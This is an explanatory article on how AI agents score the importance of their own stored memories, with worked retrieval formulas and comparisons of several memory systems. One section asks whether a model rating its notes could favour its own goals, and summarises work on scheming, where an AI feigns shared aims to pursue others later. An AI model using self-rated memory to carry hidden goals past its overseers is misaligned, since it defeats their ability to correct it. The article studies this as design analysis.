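# Importance Scores That AI Agents Assign to Their Own Memories

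## What an importance score is and why it matters who assigns it

An importance score is a number that indicates how much one of an AI agent's stored notes matters. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. In each cycle, the model reads a goal and a list of tools and chooses an action, then software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. Many agents also write notes to use after the loop has stopped. When an agent has more notes than it can reread, the system has to select some of them. In a number of systems, the selection depends partly on a score that the language model gave each note when the note was written.

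Agents need notes because a language model carries nothing over from one session to the next. Each session starts with a blank prompt (all the text the model reads before it responds). In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called this the core challenge of long-running agents: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on the same code all week. Without notes, it has to relearn the project's layout every Monday morning, and it retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. The remedy is a memory store, which is text outside the model that later sessions can read. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) explains that the store affects behaviour only through what the agent reads back from it, because the model's weights (the numbers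 set by training) do not change as the store grows.

The simplest design would load the whole store every time. This works for short files, such as the rule files described in *Memorix* (2026), which agent software inserts into the prompt in full before the loop begins. Records of experience grow too long for this. Prompts can now hold a million tokens (words or parts of words) or more, but Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026) explain in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* that room is still scarce because models lose track of information in the middle of a long text, and rereading the entire history at every turn takes money and time. Anthropic likewise describes a gradual loss of precision as prompts lengthen. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark of tasks that depend on one another across sessions, replacing an agent that managed a memory with one that relied on a long prompt alone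 cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. Some products set a hard limit. The coding agent Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes that Claude has written for itself in each session, according to Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude remembers your project*.

Suppose an agent is helping a couple renovate their kitchen. On Monday it emails suppliers, compares prices and writes down fifty observations, each a single event or fact that may become a memory. For example, it notes that the worktop supplier will hold its discount until Friday, the plumber does not work on Thursdays, one of the owners gets a rash from epoxy resin, and the tile shop's website was down at noon. On Tuesday a new session opens, and its prompt has room for five of these observations.

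Choosing those five is called retrieval. The software could take the newest notes, but the agent may have spent the end of Monday on trivia. It could take the notes whose wording most resembles Tuesday's request, which works well for "ring the plumber" but badly for "order a sealant for the worktop", because the word "sealant" doesn't appear in the note about the rash. So designers add a score for how much each note matters in general, regardless of the day's request. Someone or something has to assign that score. If the language model did so on Monday afternoon, while looking for a cheap worktop, it may have given the discount a 9 and the rash a 4.

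### Where the score came from, and how common it is

The idea goes back to *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which simulated a town of twenty-five characters. Each character had a running list of observations in plain English. To decide which memories to include in a character's prompt, the software combined how recently the character had used a memory, how closely it related to the current situation, and how important it was. To measure importance, the software prompted the language model to rate each new memory's "poignancy" from 1 to 10. "Cleaning up the room" scored 2, and "asking your crush out on a date" scored 8.

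Park and colleagues wanted believable characters, so it made sense to rate memories by poignancy. Poignancy is a less obvious measure of what a scheduling assistant or a coding agent should remember, because the most useful fact for these agents is often a dull one. Park and colleagues also presented the rating as one of many possible ways to score importance, and reported only that asking the model directly was effective.

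Sources disagree about how widely the scheme is used. Sheverev and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most retrieval-based memories still use it. Chen and Cheng (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, write instead that production systems rank memories by similarity to the current request or by recency, and *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes conventional agents as giving every memory the same weight. None of the three supports its description with a count. Sheverev and colleagues' table of systems includes many that work by other means, such as knowledge graphs or trained memory policies, so their "most" is probably an overstatement. But they also name two software packages for building agents, Mem0 and CrewAI, that rank memories by importance, recency and similarity, which suggests that the scheme is used outside research. A particular system's retrieval code will show whether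 it uses an importance term and what sets the value.

### Who decides

A model can judge importance without producing a number. As Anthropic describes them, Claude Code's notes have no scores, but by choosing what to write down, Claude in effect grades each event as worth recording or not. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) says this is difficult because Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

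In Du's view, who decides what to store, retrieve and discard is perhaps the most consequential aspect of memory design, and the least discussed. Some systems use fixed rules, such as deleting every record older than a certain number of days. Rules are predictable and easy to debug, but they don't account for context. Other systems give the model tools for writing and searching its own memory, so quality depends on how well the model follows instructions. A few train the model to manage memory, which can produce strategies that no designer specified but requires considerable training. A model-assigned importance score is a hybrid, in which a fixed rule ranks the memories and the model supplies one of the numbers the rule uses.

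Du's formal description of an agent helps to show what is at stake. In slightly simplified notation:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\; x_t,\; a_t,\; o_t,\; r_t)$$

At step $t$, the agent receives an input $x_t$, uses the retrieval function $R$ to read from its memory store $M_t$, and picks an action $a_t$ given its current goals $g_t$. The function $U$ then updates the store using the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward-like signal $r_t$. The two equations form a loop because the agent's actions determine what goes into the store, which shapes its next actions. Du warns that one bad entry can pollute the store for many steps.

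The goals $g_t$ appear only in the first equation. They still indirectly affect what the agent stores, because an agent that spends Monday looking for worktops will observe a great deal about worktops. But if the model pursuing the goal also rates the notes, with the goal still in its prompt, then $g_t$ enters the second equation directly as well. A separate rater that saw only the text of the note would remove the direct influence but not the indirect one. So it matters who assigns the score and what else the rater can see.

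### Three things "persist" can mean

When people say that a memory persists, they may mean that it was stored, that it survived maintenance, or that it can be retrieved. *Agent Memory* (2026) treats these as separate stages of a memory system, and a note can pass one stage and fail at the next.

*Being stored.* The note enters the memory store in the first place. The decision to let it in is admission.

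*Escaping deletion.* Many systems run a consolidation pass that merges, rewrites or removes old memories, and a note can disappear there without anyone having chosen to delete it. Du describes a hypothetical agent that handles fifty interactions a day and repeatedly summarises its own history. By the end of a week, that history has been compressed at least three times. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly is the sort of rare detail that tends to get lost.

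A note is *retrieved* when it reaches the prompt of a later session. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) separates the whole repository from the part that an agent retrieves at a given step, and only that part can affect what the agent does. The simulated town's software kept a comprehensive record of each character's experience, but failure to retrieve the relevant memory was still among the most common errors.

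An experiment by Chen and Cheng shows that a good method for retrieval can be useless for deletion. They used 479 chat histories of about 500 turns each, in which the benchmark's designers had flagged the turns needed to answer a later question. A program ranked the turns, kept the top 30% and deleted the rest. When it ranked turns by similarity to the later question, 97.9% of the needed turns survived. When it ranked them by similarity to the topic of the current session, 28.6% survived, about as many as with random deletion. The second ranking is the realistic one for deletion, because an agent has to delete memories before it knows what anyone will ask. A small text-comparison model measured the similarity, so the experiment does not show how well a language model's own ratings would have done.

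A mistakenly low score does more harm when a system deletes low-scoring notes than when it only ranks them. In Park and colleagues' design, a low rating moves a memory down the ranking, but the agent can still retrieve it if it matches the current situation closely enough. In a system that deletes low-scoring notes, the kitchen agent would permanently lose the fact about the epoxy rash, which it rated 4.

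### Two questions about model-assigned scores

When a model rates a memory, do its concerns at that moment determine what the agent recalls in later sessions? Does the model systematically give high scores to memories that state or serve a goal the agent is pursuing?

The two questions could have different answers. A model's concerns might shift its ratings without favouring notes about its goal, and a clear preference for such notes would have little effect in a system that gives importance a small weight. A yes to both would not be bad in itself, since the kitchen agent should remember facts about the kitchen, and Chen and Cheng include relevance to the agent's goal among seven factors that should raise a memory's value. "Systematically high" therefore needs a point of comparison. Comparing the score with how useful the note turns out to be in later sessions would test whether the score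 is too high. Comparing it with the score that the same model gives the same note when no goal is in its prompt would test whether the goal raised it.

All this is ordinary engineering when the aim belongs to the user, but it becomes a safety matter if an agent has an aim that its developers or users would reject. The case that worries researchers most is scheming, where an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue different ones later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines the term more narrowly, as performing well in training specifically to gain power afterwards, for the system itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith gave a probability of about 25%, which he described as a gut figure, that the standard training methods of the time would produce a schemer if the model was goal-directed, understood its own situation and was somewhat more capable than humans.

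Scheming in this sense requires a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about what happens after the episode ends. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training actively pressures a model to optimise, which need not match what people would call a session. A model rewarded only for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes could still learn the goal of collecting gold coins for ever. For agents with memory stores, it is more practical to count any aim about what happens after the present session or training episode ends. This looser definition includes many harmless aims, such as "Finish the kitchen by June", which the couple would want the agent to keep overnight.

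Carlsmith's report is mainly about goals that training builds into a model's weights, which are present in every session whatever the memory store contains. A goal that exists only as a written note is easier to lose, because it has to be saved to the store, kept during clean-up and retrieved into a prompt. The importance score can affect each step.

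## How the score decides what an agent recalls

In the software Park and colleagues wrote for their simulated town, the importance score helped rank memories for retrieval and determined when a character paused to draw general conclusions from recent events. Both uses involve only simple arithmetic, and working through it shows how much a single point on the rating scale can change.

### Rating the memory

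The software stored each new memory with a record of when it was created and last accessed. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the memory's poignancy from 1 to 10, using a prompt that gave examples only for the two ends of the scale. A 1 was "purely mundane", such as brushing teeth or making the bed, and a 10 was "extremely poignant", such as a break-up or a college acceptance.

These examples all come from private life, and designers who adapted the scheme for other work changed the question. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of coding agents, kept the 1-to-10 scale but asked how relevant an item would be to the rest of a software-engineering task. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of a library for simulations with language-model agents, asks for a grade from 1 to 5 for how much the memory helps with the task and describes every grade in words. The prompt that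 Park and colleagues printed contains only the memory being rated, while Mesa-LLM adds up to five of the agent's latest memories to give the rater some idea of what the agent has been doing.

The software requests the rating once, when it creates the memory, and never revises it. *MEMOIR* (2026), which proposes a score that changes with use, calls the original importance term static for this reason. In an assignment from Stanford's *CS 222*, a course on AI agents and simulations, students write one function that calculates recency and another that calculates relevance, but their importance function only looks up an existing number. Suppose the couple renovating their kitchen decide on Wednesday to seal the worktop with epoxy resin. The note about the owner's rash may now be the agent's most important memory, but its rating is still Monday's 4, so only its recency and relevance scores can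 move it up the ranking.

### Recency and relevance

Recency falls by half a per cent for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the memory:

$$\text{recency} = 0.995^{h}$$

Here $h$ is the number of hours since the software last retrieved the memory. Recency starts at 1, drops to about 0.89 after a day and reaches one half after roughly 138 hours, or nearly six days. Each retrieval resets it to 1.

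Relevance measures how closely a memory relates to the current situation. The software first turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for a query that describes the situation. It then compares the two lists by cosine similarity:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{m \cdot q}{\lVert m \rVert \, \lVert q \rVert}$$

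The top of the fraction multiplies the memory's list $m$ and the query's list $q$ number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space, so that only their directions affect the similarity. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction and have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have a similarity of 0.

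In Park and colleagues' example, a student is discussing a chemistry test with a classmate. Memories about the teacher and schoolwork should score high on relevance, and memories about breakfast should score low. Because embeddings represent meaning, they can match texts that share no words. The note about resin might therefore match an order for worktop sealant fairly closely, although a dozen notes about worktop prices might match the order better.

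### Putting the numbers on one scale

Importance runs up to 10 and recency never exceeds 1, so adding the raw numbers would let importance swamp everything else. The software avoids this with min-max scaling, which stretches or shrinks each set of numbers to run from 0 to 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

The lowest value in the set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If all the values are the same, the scaling formula would divide by zero. In that case, Mesa-LLM, whose scaling function mirrors the one in the released generative-agents code, gives every memory the midpoint, 0.5. If a model rated every memory 5, its importance scores would therefore not affect the ranking.

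The final score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{1}\,\text{recency}' + \alpha_{2}\,\text{importance}' + \alpha_{3}\,\text{relevance}'$$

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1, so the highest possible score is 3. The software then fills the available space in the prompt with the highest-scoring memories.

Because of the scaling, the amount a rating adds to a memory's score depends on the range of ratings in the store. If the ratings run from 1 to 9, one extra point adds 0.125 to the score. If they run only from 3 to 6, it adds 0.333. Scaling affects recency in the same way. Park and colleagues' simulation lasted two game days, so no memory's raw recency could fall below about 0.79. Scaling stretched that small difference across the whole range from 0 to 1, so the memory that had gone longest without retrieval scored 0 for recency even if it was only two days old.

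### Two memories compete for one place

Suppose an agent's prompt has room for one more memory. The software last retrieved the memories in the store between 0 and 200 hours ago, and their importance ratings range from 1 to 9. Memory A, about the agent's own project, is 100 hours old, and the model rated its importance 8. Memory B, a correction from a user, is 10 hours old, and the model rated its importance 3. Their scaled relevance to the current request is 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B.

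The raw recency of A is 0.995 to the power of 100, or 0.6058. The lowest raw recency in the store is 0.3670 and the highest is 1, so A's scaled recency is (0.6058 − 0.3670) / (1 − 0.3670), or about 0.377. The same calculation gives B about 0.923. A's scaled importance is (8 − 1) / (9 − 1) = 0.875, and B's is (3 − 1) / (9 − 1) = 0.25.

| | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
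| Memory A, rated 8 | 0.377 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1.752 |
| Memory B, rated 3 | 0.923 | 0.250 | 0.7 | 1.873 |
| Memory A, rated 9 | 0.377 | 1.000 | 0.5 | 1.877 |

With the first rating, the agent recalls the user's correction. If the model had rated A one point higher, the agent would recall its own project instead. The extra point helps A about as much as being a day newer would. Most pairs of memories will not be this close, so a slightly inflated rating matters mainly for memories near the cut-off.

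The effect can grow, however, because recency is measured from a memory's last retrieval. Suppose A got the 9 and took the place in the prompt, and a similar request arrives ten hours later, with the range of the store unchanged. A was last retrieved 10 hours ago and scores 2.423, while B was last retrieved 20 hours ago and scores 1.799. A's lead has grown from less than 0.005 to more than 0.6, although the model has not rated anything again. Any retrieved memory gets this boost, whether it was retrieved because of its importance or its relevance. If both memories had fitted into the prompt, both would have had their recency reset.

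A designer can choose what counts as a use of a memory. In some of the older retention rules that *Measure Before You Manage* examined, the software updated an item's access time whenever it automatically included the item in the prompt, so access times did not show what the agent had asked for. For its adaptation of the generative-agents formula, the study used a separate clock that automatic inclusion did not reset. The clock still reset when the selection rule selected an item, so previously selected items kept their advantage.

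An unrelated memory can also change the order of A and B. Suppose A is rated 9 and the model then rates a third memory 10. The importance scale now runs from 1 to 10, so A's share drops to 0.889 and B's to 0.222. The totals become 1.766 for A and 1.845 for B, so B, the user's correction, ranks first again. To tell whether the agent will recall a memory, an auditor therefore needs the ratings of every memory in the store, the access times and the query, not just that memory's own rating.

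### The choice of weights

Equal weights are a common starting point. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the equal-weight sum as the standard formula. *Enhancing memory retrieval in generative agents through LLM-trained cross attention networks* compares a trained replacement against a baseline that uses a weighted sum of the same three terms, with the same hourly decay.

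Other weights can change the result considerably. *Measure Before You Manage* multiplies recency by 0.5, relevance by 3 and importance by 2, so importance counts four times as much as recency. With those weights and the scaled values from the table, A scores 3.439 at its original rating of 8, and B scores 3.061. A would still score higher than B with a rating of 7. This comparison leaves out the study's faster decay, which is 0.99 per step of the agent's work. A builder who copies the rating prompt from one system and the weights from another may give the model's rating much more influence than either designer intended.

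Adding a term has a similar effect. In an exercise from *Agentic Large Language Models*, students compare the standard formula with one that includes the emotional charge of each memory. The software assesses this charge when it creates the memory, scales its strength to between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by 1.5 if the emotion is negative. All four terms have a weight of 1. A memory of a break-up would score higher through both the poignancy rating and the emotional term, which could contribute more than any other term.

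### When the agent draws general conclusions

The score also triggers reflection, in which a character forms general statements from particular memories. Park and colleagues added reflection because characters with only raw observations were poor at generalising. When a user asked Klaus, a student, which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he met often but only in passing. With reflection, the software could infer from Klaus's many hours of study that he was passionate about research, and could also infer that Maria shared this interest, so Klaus chose her instead.

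Reflection began when the importance scores of a character's latest events added up to more than 150. Passing that threshold takes 76 events rated 2 or 19 events rated 8. The characters reflected roughly two or three times a day. If the kitchen agent used the same rule and rated Monday's fifty observations 3 on average, the total would be exactly 150 and the agent would not reflect that day. With an average of 4, it would reflect before the evening.

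Once reflection starts, the software gives the language model the character's 100 most recent records and prompts it for the three most salient high-level questions that can be answered from them. The software uses each question as a query to retrieve relevant memories. The model writes insights from those memories and cites the records that support each one. The software stores each insight with pointers to those records.

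The ratings therefore determine when the agent generalises, while the first set of records it uses depends only on which ones are newest. An agent that rates every project event 8 will reflect about four times as often during project work as one that rates the same events 2, and project events will fill much of the recent record at those times. Ratings can also affect the evidence the software gathers for each question, because the retrieval formula includes importance.

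The software stores the resulting insights as memories too, so an insight can take the place of an observation in a later prompt. The agent can also reflect on these insights and draw further ones from them. The characters' plans are stored as memories as well, and the software considers them during retrieval. When Eddy, a music student, planned to spend an afternoon on his composition, the software stored that plan and could include it in a later prompt.

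### Low-rated memories remain in the store

Sheverev and colleagues describe the store as append-only, meaning that the software adds memories but never removes them. A low rating can lower a memory's score by at most one of the three available points. A memory with the lowest rating in the store can still score 2 if it is both the freshest and the most relevant, which would beat A and B in every equal-weight comparison above except the one where A has recently been retrieved.

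A small example comes from Jeong (2024), in *Reimagining Generative Agents*, a master's thesis that rebuilt the design in a three-dimensional world. It prints three memories of a character called Alice, a school pupil who likes coding. An idle office chair has an importance score of 0.1, and a summary of ideas for her coding project has 0.6. The software created the memory of the chair on the morning of 11 May and last accessed it on the afternoon of 13 May, more than two days later. Its low score had not kept it out of use. (Three entries are far too few to show whether the model favours a character's own projects.)

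Retrieval can still fail. When Park and colleagues asked a character named Tom about a Valentine's Day party, he said he wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered that he was supposed to discuss the local election there. The software had retrieved his plan for the party but not his memory of hearing about it. Another character, Rajiv, said he had not been following the election closely, although he had heard about one of the candidates. Park and colleagues do not report which part of the formula caused these failures, so the failures are not evidence of bad importance ratings.

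The missing memory was still in Tom's store. A more specific question might have retrieved it, and a developer who suspected a problem could have found it, changed the weights and tried again. A deleted memory can't be recovered in these ways. Mesa-LLM is based on the same scoring idea but keeps only 200 memories by default. When the store is full, each new memory replaces the oldest one, even if that memory has a high importance score.

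### What the experiments tested

Park and colleagues tested their design with ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to find out what it contributes. After two simulated days, they interviewed the characters about themselves, their memories, their plans, their likely reactions and their broader reflections. The answers came from the full system, three reduced versions, and crowdworkers playing the characters. A hundred people ranked the answers by believability, and a statistical method similar to the one used for chess ratings turned the rankings into scores.

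The full system scored 29.89. Without access to reflections, the score fell to 26.88, and without reflections or plans it fell to 25.64. The crowdworkers' answers scored 22.95. The version with no access to observations, reflections or plans scored lowest, at 21.21. All pairwise differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without all three.

These comparisons show that the stored memories and the reflections made the characters more believable, but they don't isolate the effect of the importance score, because none of the reduced versions removed only that score from the formula. The loss of about 3 points without reflections supports having them, but a timer that triggered one every eight hours might have worked just as well as a sum of ratings. All the versions also drew on memories from the same two-day run of the full system, so the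 ratings had already influenced what the characters did and the memories they had before the interviews began. Park and colleagues left the tuning of the recency, importance and relevance functions to future work.

A direct test would keep the memories and queries the same, set the importance weight to 0, and check which memories drop out of the prompt and whether the agent's answers get worse. A useful second test would shuffle the model's ratings among the memories, to separate the value of the model's judgements from the effect of adding a third number to the sum.

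*Measure Before You Manage* comes somewhat closer, because it compares its version of the full formula with simpler rules on the same coding tasks. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and eight tasks produced complete results. The study counted how often the agent exactly repeated an earlier tool call, which can be a sign of forgetting, although the count also includes tests rerun after an edit. The agent made an average of 0.375 fewer repeated calls per task with the formula than with a rule that favoured the newest items. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.25 fewer calls to 0.375 more, so the result is compatible with no benefit. The study had no valid measure of whether the agent repaired the software, and it did not test the importance term separately.

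Over the eight tasks, the agent made 198 ordinary calls to the language model and another 285 to rate importance. Runs with the formula took on average 67 seconds longer than runs with the newest-first rule, though some of the extra time may have come from differences in what the agent did.

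## Where later systems let the model decide what is kept

In the simulated town, a low rating could only move a memory down a ranking. In some later systems, the model's judgement affects how fast a memory fades or which memory the software deletes, and in others the model decides whether to write anything down. Any of these systems can be classified by who makes the judgement, when it is made, and what it affects.

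The question of who judges a memory includes what information the judge has, such as the agent's current task. Timing matters because a later judge has more evidence of which notes turned out to be useful. How the judgement is used largely determines how serious a mistake is, from a worse place in a list to permanent loss of the note.

Six designs cover most of the combinations. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works out what a user wants beyond the literal question and ranks the notes in its memory by a weighted sum. The software library LangChain includes a memory that ranks notes in a similar way. *Digital Life Project* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives three-dimensional characters memories that fade. The chat memory in *SF-AMS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deletes its lowest-scoring entry when full. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents the file commands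 that Claude uses to write its own notes, and Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a separate run that reorganises notes between sessions.

| System | Who judges | When | What the judgement does | Can a low rating be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA, Li and colleagues | A language model, or a keyword rule as a fallback | When the event enters the store | Ranks memories | Its effect can, because other terms can outweigh it |
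| Generative-agent memory, LangChain | A language model | When the event enters the store | Ranks memories and can trigger reflection | Its effect can, as in AURA |
| Digital Life Project, Cai and colleagues | A language model playing the character | After each episode | Slows fading | By use, until the memory fades below a threshold |
| SF-AMS, Yang and colleagues | A language model, plus fixed weights for entities | After an exchange with the user | Sets how much each use extends a memory's life | By use, until deletion |
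| Memory tool, Anthropic | Claude, while it works on the task | At any point in a session | Puts a note in the store or leaves it out | Only from a separate record of the session |
| Dreaming, Anthropic | Claude, in a separate run | Between sessions | Merges, replaces or promotes notes | Yes, if the developer keeps the old store |

Researchers have paid less attention to the last column than to the others. A survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, cited in Bronsdon's *The State of Agent Memory* (2026), found more work on accumulating and retrieving stored material than on governing it, recovering it or giving it up.

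### Scores that rank

AURA scores a memory with this formula:

$$\text{score} = 0.3\,e^{-0.01\,(t - t_m)} + 0.4\,\frac{\text{importance}}{10} + 0.3\,\text{similarity}$$

Here $t - t_m$ is the memory's age. Similarity depends on shared keywords, not embeddings. Li and colleagues chose keywords to make their results easier to reproduce, but this makes the ranking depend more on the importance rating. The kitchen agent's note about resin shares no keyword with an order for sealant, so its rank would depend only on its age and its importance rating of 4.

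Each extra rating point always adds 0.04 to a memory's score, because the formula divides the rating by 10 instead of rescaling it against the other ratings in the store. A new memory therefore cannot reverse the order of two old ones, as it did with memories A and B under min-max scaling, but the order can still change as memories age. Suppose A is 100 time steps old, with a rating of 8 and a similarity of 0.5, and B is 10 steps old, with a rating of 3 and a similarity of 0.7. B leads by 0.601 to 0.580. Fifteen steps later, with the same ratings and similarities, A leads by 0.565 to 0.564. Ratings count for more as a store gets older because the recency term shrinks towards zero while the rating stays fixed.

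AURA uses a short prompt to have a language model rate an event's importance from 1 to 10. If no model is available, a keyword rule assigns a score based on emotional salience. A store could contain ratings from both methods, so it would be sensible to record which one produced each rating. AURA starts a reflection after every ten observations, whatever their ratings, so inflated scores cannot trigger reflection early.

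The 0.4 is a default value rather than a finding. Li and colleagues say the memory stage is not their contribution, and their main experiments test how the agent looks up hidden information before it answers.

LangChain sets its importance weight to 0.15 by default. This is not directly comparable with AURA's weight, because AURA's three weights add up to 1 and LangChain's documentation lists the importance weight on its own. If recency and similarity can each contribute up to 1, as in the original formula, importance makes up at most 7% of LangChain's maximum score, compared with 40% of AURA's. Summed importance can also trigger reflection, as in the original design, but LangChain sets no default threshold, so the developer has to choose one.

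In both designs, as in the original, a low rating makes a memory less likely to be retrieved but does not delete it, and a developer who distrusts the ratings can have another model rate the memories again.

### Scores that slow forgetting

Cai and colleagues wanted to fix a problem with the simulated town, where each character's store kept growing and the relevant memory became harder to find. They gave every memory a value that falls over time:

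$$r = a + (1 - a)\,e^{-k\,\Delta T / (2Np)}$$

$\Delta T$ is the number of episodes since the character last recalled the memory, $N$ is how many times the software has accessed it, and $p$ is its poignancy from 1 to 9. The constants $a$ and $k$ set the floor and the steepness of the curve. Cai and colleagues call $r$ the forgetting rate, although a high value means the character remembers well. Once $r$ drops below a threshold, the software no longer retrieves the memory.

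Poignancy therefore has a large effect on the forgetting curve. Rearranging the formula shows that the number of episodes a memory lasts without being recalled is proportional to $N \times p$, whatever constants the designer chooses (as long as the threshold is above the floor $a$, since otherwise nothing is forgotten). If a memory with a poignancy of 3 lasts four episodes, one with a poignancy of 9 and the same number of accesses lasts twelve. A memory with a poignancy of 3 needs three accesses to last as long as one with a poignancy of 9 and a single access. The count has to start at 1, because the formula would divide by zero for a memory with no accesses.

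The software also multiplies $r$ by the memory's similarity to the current situation to decide what to retrieve. A low rating therefore makes a memory fade faster and reduces its chance of being recalled and refreshed. A memory above the threshold can still be retrieved if it matches the situation closely enough. Once it falls below, it can't be retrieved, so its access count stays the same, the time since its last recall keeps growing, and the formula can't bring it back. Cai and colleagues do not say whether the software also erases the text. If it doesn't, a developer could recover the memory by lowering the threshold.

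A model playing the character assigns the ratings. After each episode, the software gives the model the conversation and the character's personality, emotions, motivations and beliefs, and prompts it to list the key events. The model returns each event with a poignancy rating. For example, it gave a 7 to an event in which a young man named Jack asked his older self about a bookshelf. Events the model leaves off the list are never rated, so this step decides both which events are kept and how important they are.

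The rater of a fictional character's memories is meant to share the character's motivations. If a designer used the same setup for a work agent, the rater would be given the agent's current goals every time it scored a memory.

### Scores that delete

SF-AMS, short for Strategic Forgetting for Agent Memory Systems, holds at most 300 memories in its main experiments. When the store is full and a new memory arrives, the software deletes whichever memory has the lowest "survival potential", which may be the new one. This number depends on an importance score that combines the model's rating $S$, between 0 and 1, with fixed weights for the kinds of entity that the memory mentions:

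$$I = \text{Norm}\Big(\alpha S + (1 - \alpha) \sum_k \mathbf{1}_k\, w_k\Big)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}_k$ is 1 if the memory mentions an entity of type $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_k$ is the weight for that type, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the model and the entities. Norm is min-max scaling across the memories currently in the store. In slightly simplified notation, the software then updates the survival potential $\Phi$ at every step:

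$$\Phi_{t+1} = \max\{0,\; \Phi_t + I\,U_t\,D - \lambda\}$$

$U_t$ is 1 if the software retrieved the memory during that step and 0 otherwise. $D$ is above 1 for a memory unlike the others and below 1 for a near-duplicate. Every memory loses $\lambda$ at each step.

In this formula, a high rating makes each use of a memory worth more, but it does not preserve the memory by itself. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 and $D$ at 1, a memory with an importance of 0.9 holds its level if the agent uses it in one step out of nine, while a memory with an importance of 0.3 needs one step in three. Below 0.1, a memory loses ground even if the agent uses it at every step. The scaling also gives the lowest-scoring memory in the store an importance of 0, so using it has no benefit until a memory with a lower score arrives. Because survival potential also affects retrieval, a high score also makes a memory more likely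 to be used.

Yang and colleagues print the rating prompt, which divides the score among five qualities:

- stability over time (30%)
- relevance to the user's core identity (25%)
- frequency of use (20%)
- timeliness (15%)
- emotional intensity (10%).

The paper describes the rating as depending on the task, but the printed prompt contains only one user message and the assistant's reply. A fifth of the score is supposed to reflect how often a fact comes up, including whether it appears in several conversations, but a single exchange does not contain that information.

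The prompt puts temporary, time-sensitive information between 0.20 and 0.40 and lasting facts about the user near the top of the scale. With this prompt, the kitchen agent might reverse Monday's ratings, because the worktop discount expires on Friday and the owner's rash would probably count as a lasting fact. The wording of a rating prompt can therefore lower the scores of memories the current project needs, as well as raise them.

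Yang and colleagues sorted memories into four levels of importance and counted how many the software deleted. It deleted none of the 305 in the top level, 14.85% of the 409 in the second, 39.83% of the 1,413 in the third and 64.74% of the 744 in the lowest. The third level lost the most memories, about 563, compared with about 482 from the lowest. Because the levels are bands of the same score that drives deletion, these results mostly confirm that the rule worked as designed and do not show that the ratings were right.

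Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this pattern. With decay at full strength, survival potential averaged 0.0000 in the top level and 0.0048 in the lowest, so a rule that always deleted the memory with the smallest value would tend to remove top-level memories first. The store averaged about 366 memories in that test, above the cap of 300 in the main experiments, so the test may not have deleted memories in the usual way. Before reusing the design, it would be worth checking what the code does when many memories have values close to zero.

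Two experiments offer evidence on whether the scoring helps. The first used LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, and scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. On open-domain questions, removing the model's rating cut the score from 32.76 to 10.60. But the agent scored higher, 13.69, with no memory system at all, so removing the rating probably disrupted the rest of the system. The drop therefore likely overstates the value of the model's judgement.

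The second experiment compared ways of choosing which memories to delete, with caps of 20 to 240 memories. At every cap, SF-AMS did better than deleting the oldest memory, the least recently used one or a random one. This experiment is more relevant to deletion than the first, but the SF-AMS rule also relies on use, entities and duplication.

A low rating in SF-AMS can be reversed only until the memory is deleted. After that, the agent can recover the fact only if the software kept the original conversation elsewhere. Keeping everything isn't safe either. Bronsdon cites a study in which, after facts had changed, an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

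### Notes without scores

With Anthropic's memory tool, as with Claude Code's notes, the model either saves an event or doesn't, without giving it a score. Claude has commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a memory directory, and the developer's application carries them out.

Before Claude starts a task, it checks the directory of existing notes, which lists the names and sizes of files up to two levels deep, and decides which files to open. A useful fact in a file called "misc" may well go unread. Position can matter too: in Claude Code, a fact below the 200-line loading limit is less likely to be read.

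In this design, the model doing the task decides what to keep. Anthropic automatically adds instructions to the prompt for Claude to record "status / progress / thoughts" as it works and to assume that it could lose anything it hasn't written down. An agent that follows these instructions will write many notes about its goals, so a large number of notes about the current project are not, on their own, evidence that the model overrates such notes.

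Developers can tell Claude to record only information relevant to a particular topic. They can also decide in advance which files it will keep. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends using the first session to create a progress log, a checklist of features and a reference to any start-up script. Claude then reads these at the start of each later session. It should mark a feature as complete only after testing it from end to end.

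The memory tool can also protect facts from compaction, in which software summarises the older part of a long conversation to free up room in the prompt. Facts the model has saved to a file remain available afterwards.

If Claude never writes an event down, the memory store contains nothing to re-rate. A person could find the event in a transcript, if the developer kept one, but a later session with only the memory files could not. Deletions are easier to protect against because the developer's application carries out every command and could move a "deleted" file to an archive. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, about the company's hosted agent service, also lists audit logs and shared stores that agents can read but not change.

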